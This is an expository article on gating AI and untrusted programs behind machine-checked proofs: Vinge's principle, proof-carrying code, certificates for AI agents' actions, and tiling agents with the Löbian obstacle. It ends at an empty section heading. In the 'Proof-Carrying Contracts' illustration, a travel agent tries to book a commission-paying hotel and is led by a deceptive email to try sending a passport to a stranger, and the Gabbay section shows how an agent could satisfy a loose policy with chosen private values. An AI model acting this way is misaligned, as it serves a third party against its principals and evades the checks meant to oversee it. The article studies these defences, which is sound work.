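# Checking proofs of safety instead of predicting a smarter agent's behavior

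## Why a smarter agent's moves cannot be foreseen, and what can be proved instead

Checking a proof is one way to decide whether to rely on a machine that is more capable than the people or programs responsible for it. The machine, or a tool that works alongside it, supplies a mathematical proof that the machine's behavior will stay within stated limits, and a simple program checks each step. The machine may act only if every step is valid. Researchers have studied this approach for agents that rewrite their own code since 2003. Since 2024 it has also been central to guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Predicting what the machine will do, and approving or rejecting it on that basis, becomes difficult once the machine is better at its task than whoever makes the prediction.

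### Vinge's principle

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess program, defeated the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. If one of its programmers could have foreseen every move it would make, that programmer could have played the same moves against Kasparov and done just as well. None of the programmers could play at that level, so none of them could have foreseen the moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, makes the general point that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

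Vinge's principle is that in a sufficiently complicated domain, a less capable agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one, even when it knows that agent's goal. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story close to the theme of the first human with amplified intelligence. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces, he recalls that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

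The principle concerns predicting every move a smarter agent makes. A club player can often guess a single move of Deep Blue's, such as an obvious recapture, but cannot have a method that predicts every move correctly, because they could use it to play as well as Deep Blue.

One reader of the Arbital entry objected that anybody could, in theory, find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations with pencil and paper. This is correct, although the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle is best read as a claim about predictors with limited time and computing power. Working through the calculations amounts to running the program very slowly, and even that would not have let the programmers predict its moves in the match, because the positions depended on Kasparov's replies, which they could not compute.

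AISafety.info's introductory page *What is Vinge's principle?* restricts the principle to "rich" domains. A domain is rich for agents at a given level of ability if they cannot make perfect decisions in it. Chess is rich because the space of strategies is too large and irregular for anyone to find the best ones. Geopolitics is rich because nothing known about how it works puts a firm limit on what an actor could achieve. A practical sign of richness is that people keep discovering better strategies.

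Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain for most adults. Every position has a known best move, or several equally good ones, and the player who goes first can always force at least a draw. A superintelligent opponent might choose among equally good moves in a way that nobody could guess, but its choice would not affect this guarantee. AISafety.info adds that the opponent must be playing fair, and Arbital likewise limits the exception to domains that are simple and "sufficiently closed". If the opponent could distract the other player and alter the marks, knowing the best move in every position would no longer guarantee a draw.

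### Unsure of the move, sure of the result

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to try to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose them. The stronger an observer believes a chess program is, the more confident they are that it will win and the less confident they are about its next move. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty and explains it with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue.

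At each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue could make. Even an observer who knows nothing about chess strategy can assign well-calibrated probabilities, for example by giving each of 20 legal moves a 5 percent chance. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about the outcome of the game. Deep Blue will probably win, while RandomBlue will lose to any competent opponent.

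A surprising move also has different implications in the two games. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if it estimates the value of *z* to be higher than that of every alternative *y* (EU[*z*] > EU[*y*] for all *y* other than *z*). If the observer had thought *z* unlikely, the best explanation is that Deep Blue saw an advantage in the move that the observer missed, and that its opponent's prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has randomly chosen a move that the observer had reason to think poor, and its opponent can expect to win sooner.

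The same odds on each move can go with very different odds on the result because real reasoners lack what Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call logical omniscience. They imagine a ball dropping into a complicated Rube Goldberg machine with two exits. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly which machine it is also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner can have the full plans and still not know, because tracing the ball's path takes too much work. Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position with their own code. They could not compute its consequences move by move, so their understanding of how it selected moves gave them information about the result that no list of odds for the next move contained.

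Confidence that an agent will achieve its goal is reassuring only if the goal is good. AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains that if a superintelligence's goals conflicted with human ones, people could expect it to succeed without being able to say what it would do. Knowing that an agent is competent is therefore no basis for approving it. Whoever approves it needs to establish something about how it chooses, or about limits that its choices will stay within.

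### Vingean reflection

IBM's programmers had to decide whether to run Deep Blue before they could know what it would play. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that they could do so responsibly by reasoning about how the program searched through trees of possible moves and replies. This gave them "a well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares defined this sort of reasoning in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*. They use "Vingean reflection" to mean an agent's reliable reasoning about its own future versions, even if those versions are far more intelligent than the agent is now. Others use the term more broadly, for reasoning about any agent whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict.

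Any person or program that builds or modifies an agent more capable than itself faces this problem. The literature calls the new agent a successor, even when it is a modified version of the builder. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that the builder decides exactly which successor to make, but the successor is much more intelligent, so each has all the power in a different sense. Soares and Fallenstein expect that people may never specify a superintelligent system directly, and may instead specify a generally intelligent system that creates or becomes one. The reliability of the final system would then depend on the initial system's reasoning about its successors. According to Arbital, even the decision to keep thinking raises the same problem. A chess player able to model itself would not spend another minute on a position if it expected its further thoughts to aim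 at losing, but it cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be.

Soares and Fallenstein reject simulation as a general method for approving a successor agent. In simulation, the parent agent works out what the successor would do in each situation and approves it if all the results are acceptable. A parent that could do this would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any respect. Research on tiling agents, which are designs that approve successors of the same design again and again, therefore restricts how a builder may refer to its successor. The builder may mention the successor's observations, internal states and actions only inside quantifiers, in statements of the form "for every action it takes...", and never as particular items that the builder has worked out beforehand.

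A chess example shows what the rule permits. Suppose a program has a generator that lists the legal moves in a position and a search routine that picks one move from the list. If programmers prove that the generator lists only legal moves and that the search routine always returns a move from the list, they have proved that the program's move will be legal in every position, including positions nobody has seen. A tester running simulations would have to try positions one at a time and would never finish. The proof doesn't require predicting which move the program will choose. If the programmers replaced the search routine with a far stronger one, they would only have to prove again that it returns a move from the list.

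Legality is a modest property. The belief that Deep Blue would play to win rested on a good argument about its design, not a proof. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein argue that existing verification techniques could ensure that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running an entire war would be a different problem altogether. A general has much more freedom to devise strategies that no one anticipated.

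Fallenstein and Soares used formal proof even though it can establish much less than informal argument. In the abstract that MIRI published, they gave as their reason that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect Vinge's principle. They thought real agents were unlikely ever to act on formal proofs alone, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Proof has its own difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an agent tries to prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy.

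### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows by a rule from a fixed list, so the reader doesn't have to take any step on trust. Paulson (2023) remarks in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that getting a machine to accept a proof is usually much harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician, and that machine proofs have too much detail where human proofs have gaps. Checking a formal proof takes no ingenuity, even when finding it took a great deal, and this difference can be large even in simple arithmetic.

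Consider the claim that 100,160,063 is not a prime number. Somebody who sets out to establish this by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes will find the first exact divisor at 10,007, after 1,230 divisions. Somebody who receives the two factors 10,007 and 10,009 needs one multiplication:

10,007 × 10,009 = 100,090,000 + 70,063 = 100,160,063.

When each factor is one digit longer, as in 10,002,200,057 = 100,003 × 100,019, the search takes 9,593 divisions and the check is still a single multiplication, slightly longer than before. Cleverer search methods exist, but the check takes the same effort whichever one the searcher used, and it works just as well if the searcher guessed.

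The pair of factors is a simple certificate, which is evidence that establishes a stated property and that a mechanical procedure can check. In most cases that matter for safety, the certificate is a formal proof. Whatever finds the certificate is the prover, and the small program that accepts or rejects it is the checker. The prover may be brilliant, careless or hostile, but if it offers 10,007 and 10,011, the product is wrong and the checker rejects the pair.

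The checker itself has to be right. A checker that only multiplied the factors and compared the result would also accept 1 × 100,160,063, and it would count every prime number as composite. It must also confirm that both factors are greater than 1. This condition, the multiplication routine and the machine that runs it all belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to prove its claim. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, lists the compiler, linker, operating system and hardware as layers beneath a proof checker. People can gain confidence in these layers by running the same checker on independent platforms, since the platforms are very unlikely to all fail in the same way. This would not reveal a mistake in the checking program itself, so Pollack wants the program to be small enough for a person to read and understand.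 He passes on a remark by J Moore that NQTHM, an early theorem prover, was longer than all the proofs it had checked until one exceptionally long proof came along. Before then, a person who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the program.

Factors establish that something exists, whereas a safety claim usually covers every case, as in "for every position". Certificates can support those claims too. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false that makes the formula true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 settings, about 10^30. When none of them works, the solver can write a trace of its reasoning, which a checker can use to confirm the result without trying every setting. *Large proofs*, a post from the French computer science institute Inria, discusses a trace of 13 gibibytes, so even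 a simple check may be slow. Programmers have several times proved a trace checker correct, which is easier than proving a modern solver correct. Anyone with such a checker can use any solver that produces traces without trusting the solver.

To turn this into a safety measure, engineers add a gate that holds each output until the checker accepts its certificate. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for a similar requirement in programs that inspect and modify themselves, because requiring a proof for every modification makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing.

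The gate also needs a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which behavior or effects are acceptable. For the chess program, the specification was that every move be legal, as defined by the rules of chess. When the specification concerns physical effects, the proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the software's outputs affect the world. Suppose software controls a drug pump, and the specification is that the drug's concentration in the patient's blood stays below a limit. The world model would describe how each dose changes the concentration. If the model is wrong for a particular patient, that patient can still receive an overdose even though the proof is valid. Pollack saw the same limit in verified hardware and software, where the specification refers to a model of the physical world and no such model is ever complete.

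Pollack divides the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first. A person has to answer the second, and can skip the body of the proof but must read its assumptions, the statement and the definitions behind the statement. A reader can easily think a proof establishes more than it does. The factoring certificate, for example, proves that 100,160,063 is composite, but not that its factors 10,007 and 10,009 are prime. Both are, but a reader who needed the full prime factorization would need further evidence.

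For any scheme that accepts an agent's actions based on proofs, we need to ask what exactly is proved, relative to which specification and world model, and who has to trust what. Someone who checks a factorization by multiplying the factors has to trust the multiplication routine and doesn't need to trust the prover. But when an agent checks proofs about its own successor, the checker may be part of the agent whose judgment is in doubt.

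## Proof-carrying code: an outside checker for untrusted programs

When an operating system runs code that somebody else wrote, the operating system clearly owns the checker. Applications sometimes need to run small pieces of their own code inside the kernel, the core that controls memory and devices. Code runs fast there, but one stray write can crash the machine or corrupt another program's data. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) described a way for a kernel to accept such code from an unknown source. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the kernel's rules, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program.

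They tried the scheme on packet filters. A packet filter is a short routine that decides whether each packet arriving from the network should go to a particular application. If the filter runs inside the kernel, the system doesn't have to switch to the application just to discard a packet.

### From policy to proof

The system that receives the code (the host) first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which states what the host guarantees whenever it calls the program, such as where the packet is in memory. It also includes a verification-condition generator, which turns any program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the safety rules. Finally, the policy lists the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use.

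The producer of the code runs the generator on the program, finds a proof of the resulting formula by any means, and sends the machine code with the proof. The host runs the generator again on the code it receives, so it works out for itself what needs proving, and then checks that the enclosed proof is valid for that formula. If it is, the host can run the code any number of times without run-time checks. Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that this division is practical because the producer does the slow, difficult part once and the host does only the quick part.

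A program of two instructions is enough to show the steps. It is smaller than any of Necula and Lee's own examples, but it uses their packet-filter policy. The kernel puts the packet's address in register r1 and its length in bytes in r2. It promises that r2 is at least 64, the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. It also promises that the program may read the 8-byte word at address r1 + *i* whenever *i* is a multiple of 8 and 0 ≤ *i* < r2. The program loads the word that starts 8 bytes into the packet, and then returns:

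    LDQ r0, 8(r1)
    RET

The generator works backwards from the end. The policy demands nothing of the final state, so the condition for RET is simply "true". For a load instruction, the generator adds the requirement that the address be readable. The formula for the whole program is therefore:

for all values of the registers and memory, if the precondition holds, then r1 + 8 is readable.

The proof takes a few lines. The precondition gives r2 ≥ 64, so 8 < r2. Since 8 is also a nonnegative multiple of 8, we can set *i* = 8 in the kernel's guarantee about reading, which shows that r1 + 8 is readable. The proof covers every packet the kernel passes to the program.

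Suppose the program reads at offset 64 instead. The producer would need to prove 64 < r2, but the kernel guarantees only r2 ≥ 64, and a packet of exactly 64 bytes is a counterexample. No proof exists, so the host will never accept this program. The producer can repair it by adding a test that skips the load when r2 equals 64. The generator produces one condition for each path of a branch, and on the path that reaches the load, the proof can assume that r2 is not 64, which together with r2 ≥ 64 gives 64 < r2.

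A policy can be more specific than a range of allowed addresses. In another of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a user's program may write to its own data word only if the tag is not zero. They wrote a seven-instruction program that loads the data before testing the tag, as a programmer might to improve speed. Their system found the proof automatically, and the host took 1.4 milliseconds to check it.

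### Why tampering does not help

Suppose an attacker intercepts the two-instruction program and changes the offset from 8 to 64 but leaves the proof alone. The host computes the formula from the altered code and gets "r1 + 64 is readable". The enclosed proof is about r1 + 8, so the host rejects the program. If the attacker alters only the proof, it will either contain an invalid step or prove some other formula, and the host will reject the program. If the attacker changes both, and the new proof is a valid proof of the formula computed from the new code, then the new program obeys the policy.

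Some changes pass the check. If the attacker makes the program load the word into r4 instead of r0, the formula stays the same and the old proof is still valid. The altered program reads only what it is allowed to read, so the kernel is as safe as before. But the kernel reads the filter's answer from r0, so the application will now receive the wrong packets. Necula writes that any tampering is "either detected or harmless", where "harmless" means that it doesn't violate the host's policy.

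A digital signature would have caught this change, because it covers every bit of the file. But a signature shows only where the code came from. Necula and Lee observe that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. In the table below, IP, ARP and TCP are standard network protocols, and the sizes are for the whole file, including the proof.

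| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no help, thousands of times longer than checking it.

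Necula and Lee compared the speed of the proof-carrying filters with that of equivalent filters protected by three other methods. They ran them all on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, and it was about ten times slower. Filters written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3 took about twice as long as the proof-carrying ones. Software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code before it runs, came closest, and the proof-carrying filters were about 25 percent faster than those filters.

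The proof-carrying filters took longer to start because the kernel had to check their proofs first. Filter 4 made up the lost time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the slowest of these took under half a minute.

These programs suited the method very well because they were short and had no loops. For a program with a loop, the producer must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true every time the loop repeats, and a person often has to find it. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum. The routine was twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Necula doubted that proving programs correct after writing them would work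 for programs of realistic size, and thought it more promising to build compilers that produce the proof along with the code.

Linux developers have recently come back to the idea. The Linux kernel analyzes programs in eBPF, a successor to BPF, before it runs them, but the analysis is imprecise and rejects some safe programs. The proposed kernel patch *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) leaves the heavy reasoning to a program outside the kernel, which returns a proof for the kernel to check. An abstract for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference lists two other eBPF designs that separate finding a proof from checking it.

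### What the host still trusts

The host does not have to trust the producer, the producer's compiler or the theorem prover. Its trusted base still has several parts:

- **The proof checker.** Necula and Lee's was about five pages of C, and Necula used the same checker for a quite different policy by changing only the list of rules.
- **The axioms.** One false axiom could let a producer prove anything. Necula admits to choosing the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose.
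- **The verification-condition generator.** If it forgot to demand that a load address be readable, the host would check a valid proof of the wrong formula.
- **The precondition and the kernel's conduct.** The proof is worthless if the kernel calls the filter with a wrong packet length.
- **The model of the processor.** The real chip has to behave as the policy describes.

The published packet-filter policy shows how easily a formula can differ from its intended meaning. The policy's description in words limits reads to the packet and a small scratch area, but the formula permits reading any aligned 8-byte word that *starts* inside the packet. If a packet is 65 bytes long, a filter may read the word at offset 64, which extends seven bytes past the end. This is harmless if the kernel pads its packet buffers to a multiple of eight bytes, but the proof doesn't establish that the buffers are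 padded.

Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, worried about the generator. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), he reports that one commercial system's generator was 23,000 lines of C, and that a machine-checked proof of its correctness would be daunting. He proposed dropping the generator. Instead, the host defines in ordinary mathematical logic what each machine instruction does and what counts as safe, and the producer has to prove everything else from those definitions, including any general lemmas about programs.

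Two years later, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) described a working checker with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. The paper cites a finding that early web browsers able to run Java had about one security bug for every 3,000 lines. The safety specification made up 1,865 lines of the trusted base, most of them describing the Sparc processor, and the program that checks proofs and loads the code took only about 800. Most of what someone must read before trusting this system therefore concerns Pollack's second question, "What theorem is it?"

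### What the policy leaves out

Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy restricts reads, writes and the use of certain registers. It also allows only forward jumps, which guarantees that every filter finishes. It doesn't restrict which packets a filter accepts, so a filter that gives the same answer for every packet is easy to prove safe. If the filter rejects every packet, the application receives nothing. If it accepts every packet, the application receives all the traffic the kernel passes to the filter, including packets meant for other programs.

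A host can also require a program to release any lock it has taken or to stay within a resource limit, as Necula and Lee suggest. But somebody has to write each requirement as a formula about registers and memory, and few of the harms people worry about can be described that way. A requirement about effects outside the computer would also need a world model, and the proposals for guaranteed safe AI include one.

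### Certificates for the actions of AI agents

AI agents now book flights, approve invoices and deploy code, often for people who cannot inspect how they work. Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (June 2026) proposes that an agent attach a certificate to each consequential action, and that the receiving system reject any request without one. Gabbay describes this as a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code. Because the certificate concerns the action, the proposal doesn't restrict how anyone builds the agent.

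The method translates a policy into a polynomial that equals zero when an action satisfies the policy and is positive when it doesn't. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a company will pay an invoice only if the total equals the price plus the fee, and the approver's code is 7 or 9. The polynomial is:

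(total − price − fee)² + (code − 7)² × (code − 9)²

With a total of 105, a price of 100, a fee of 5 and code 9, this comes to zero. If the agent asks for a total of 110 instead, the result is 25, and the action fails.

Anyone who can see all these numbers can do the arithmetic themselves. The cryptography is useful when some of the data is private or the computation is long. A succinct proof lets the checker verify that there are values that make the polynomial zero, without seeing the private values, repeating the computation or looking inside the agent. Unlike Necula and Lee's proofs, a succinct proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and has a small probability of error.

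If the policy requires only that a suitable price and fee "exist", and both are private, an agent that wants 110 can choose a price of 105 and a fee of 5, and the certificate will be valid. The policy would have to tie the private numbers to something the agent can't choose, such as an invoice signed by the supplier. Gabbay says explicitly that a certificate proves only the formal claim, not that the policy was the right one or that the compiler translating it is free of bugs.

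Gabbay's work by June was mostly mathematical. It consisted of the translation, a theorem that the translation preserves the meaning of the logic, and some small worked examples. Turning it into a form that practical cryptographic systems can use was still in progress. Input Output (2026), a blockchain company, reports that Gabbay and Andrew Mendelsohn presented a version of this work at a workshop in Rome in May. Gabbay leaves it to future work to measure how much computation it takes to produce certificates.

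A proposal from October 2026 stays closer to the original scheme and has more supporting work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to submit an ordinary formal proof with every tool call. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and only then carries out the call. The agent has no other way to reach the outside world. Ciliberto and colleagues have also formalized the framework in Lean and published the code and proofs.

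In the main illustration, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract with a budget of 2,000 euros. The agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. The agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, a deceptive email leads it to try to send the passport to a stranger. Both calls fail because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the deception.

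The family still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. It also has to trust the ratings. They come from an AI model that both sides chose when they signed, and the contract treats them as true. If a hotel is rated 8 and pays the agency a commission, the agent can book it within the budget and prove that it kept to the contract, even if a better and cheaper hotel was available next door.

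## Tiling agents: proving that a successor is safe without predicting it

The family's Airlock is separate from the travel agent whose proofs it checks. An AI system that redesigns itself faces a harder problem, because it usually judges its successor with the same logic that the successor will use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Most changes that an AI makes to itself should leave most of its design unchanged, so they looked for agents that approve near-copies of themselves, generation after generation, like the repeating pattern of a tiled floor.

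### Two registers and a successor

The agent in their model has a goal that any outcome either meets or fails to meet. It takes an action only after proving, in a fixed formal system T, that the action will meet the goal. T must be at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, because the agent has to reason about programs and proofs, which it represents as numbers.

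In a small example, an agent's goal is for the numbers in two memory registers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. If the agent thinks of 2 and 6, it can prove that they meet the goal, since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and then write them into the registers.

Suppose the agent builds a successor to do the job instead. The successor follows the same rule, so it writes a pair of numbers only after finding a proof in T that the pair meets the goal. If it never finds one, it leaves the registers unchanged. In the model, this default outcome counts as harmless. The agent therefore has to prove only that starting the successor will lead to either the goal or the default outcome, not that the successor will succeed.

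In keeping with Vinge's principle, the parent doesn't work out which pair the successor will write, and refers to it only as "whatever pair *a* and *b* it writes". The parent reads the successor's code and reasons as follows:

1. If the successor writes *a* and *b*, then T proves that *a* + *b* = 8 and *a* × *b* = 12. (The code never reaches the write instruction without such a proof.)
2. If the successor writes nothing, the registers stay as they were.
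3. If T proves that *a* + *b* = 8 and *a* × *b* = 12, then *a* + *b* = 8 and *a* × *b* = 12.
4. If the successor writes *a* and *b*, they meet the goal. (This follows from lines 1 and 3.)
5. Starting the successor leads either to the goal or to the default outcome. (This follows from lines 2 and 4.)

Lines 1 and 2 are ordinary facts about a program, and the parent can prove them in T. The parent may act only on what it has proved in T, so it also needs a proof of line 3 in T. No such proof exists unless T is inconsistent, even though anyone who relies on T presumably thinks that what T proves is true.

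Line 3 belongs to what logicians call the soundness schema. This is a set of statements, one for each sentence φ, of the form

□φ → φ

where □φ means "T proves φ" and the arrow means "if … then". The sentence may contain variables, as line 3 does.

Pairs that meet the goal cause no difficulty. T proves that 2 and 6 have the right sum and product, so it also proves that they do *if* some further condition holds. The trouble comes from pairs that fail, such as 3 and 5. For this pair, line 3 means that if T proves both 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12, then both equations are true. T can prove that 3 × 5 is 15 and not 12, so the parent could conclude that T never proves both equations. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a system that fails to prove even one must be consistent. A proof of line 3 would therefore give a proof, in T, that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness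 theorem of 1931 rules this out for any consistent system of this kind.

In this example, a better-designed successor could avoid the problem by adding and multiplying each pair itself and writing only a pair that gives 8 and 12. The parent could then prove that the successor never writes a wrong pair, much as programmers can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves. This works because a short calculation decides whether a pair is right. An agent whose actions have distant consequences usually has no such calculation and has to reason about what will happen. If such a successor's rule is to act on whatever it can prove, the parent can't avoid line 3.

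### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that covers every sentence. It applies to any system T that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's theorem is a special case. If φ is a contradiction, then □φ → φ means that T proves no contradiction, and by Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves φ.

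The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves A, then T also proves □A. Checking a proof is a finite computation, and T can reproduce any finite computation.
- **Axiom K.** T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable, because anyone can join the two proofs together.
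- **Axiom 4.** T proves □A → □□A. This is necessitation again, carried out inside T.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then every line in the table is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | This is what L says |
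| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Necessitation, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Axiom K, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Axiom K again, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Axiom 4 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is what L says |
| 10 | □L | Necessitation, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any φ, true or false. They show that if L is provable then φ is provable. The assumption at line 7 lets us replace "φ is provable" with "φ", which gives "if L is provable then φ". This is the sentence L, so T has proved L, and φ follows.

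Let φ be the claim that 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 × 5 = 12. If T proved line 3 of the parent's argument for this pair, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that 3 × 5 = 12. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) note in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that one can write down a system whose axioms include its own soundness schema. Such a system is inconsistent, so a parent using it could approve its successor, but could also prove that any action would meet its goal.

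The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness schema, so by this argument an agent that acts only on proofs in that system cannot approve a successor that does the same.

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program for a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or exploit it. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two copies play each other, their code guarantees that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate. This has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem their cooperation is provable, and both cooperate. The theorem doesn't help the parent in the register example, because the parent's soundness schema would have to cover false sentences as well as true ones.

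### One proof at a time

The parent can still accept proofs that it can inspect. If the successor hands over its proof about 2 and 6, the parent can check each step and reach the same conclusion in T. For any particular text and any particular sentence φ, T proves "if this text is a proof of φ, then φ". If the text is a proof of φ, its steps can be repeated in T to prove φ. If it isn't, a finite check in T shows that, and the implication holds trivially. But each of these arguments covers only one text, and the parent, reasoning in T, cannot endorse in advance every proof that it might be shown.

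Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system might prove a general statement whenever it proves that each case of it is provable. A reply by the mathematician Nik Weaver, *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), shows that no consistent system can have this property if it contains Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Any such system T proves that, for each number *g*, the statement "text number *g* is not a proof of 0 = 1" is provable in T. If text *g* isn't such a proof, a computation confirms this. If it is, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including that statement. If T also had the property they asked about, it could prove that no text is a proof of 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency.

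The same limit affects a machine that delegates its mathematics. In an example that Weaver adapts from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, a machine may act only after proving a sentence A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs. The assistant uses the same system T and reports that it has proved A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable, but it can't deduce A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. In another example, the machine finds a short proof that a proof of A exists, but it can't act because the proof of A is too long to write out.

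Weaver notes that the machine can handle both examples if its rule is changed so that whenever A permits an action, "A is provable" permits it too. But the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and the new rule wouldn't let it act, even though either half would permit the action. A parent that builds a successor faces a larger version of this difficulty. It has no particular sentence to accept, because it is deciding now about all the judgments the successor might make later.

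### A chain that runs out

A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. If the parent uses T₇ and the successor uses T₆, line 3 becomes "if T₆ proves it, then it is true", which is an axiom of T₇. The parent can now complete its argument, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because T₇ doesn't include the soundness schema for T₇.

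The successor can approve an agent that uses T₅, and that agent can approve one that uses T₄. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting from T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times in this way. The last agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite by the same argument.

Starting from a higher system only postpones this. We could combine all the numbered systems into one, usually written T_ω, which proves that each of them is sound. An agent using T_ω can choose any of the numbered systems for its successor, but it has to choose a particular one. If it chooses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, a million rewrites are left. Mathematicians can continue the numbering beyond ω with larger infinite numbers, called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the agent's line of successors must still end.

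An agent also loses mathematical ability with each step down. Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach zero, though they can grow enormously first. Peano arithmetic can prove this for the sequence from any one starting number, but not for all of them at once. A stronger system, made by adding a soundness schema for Peano arithmetic but not for the new system itself, can prove it for all of them. An agent that stepped down from this system to Peano arithmetic would therefore lose the ability to prove the theorem, which is a serious defect in a design meant for self-improvement.

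### Repairs that allow too much

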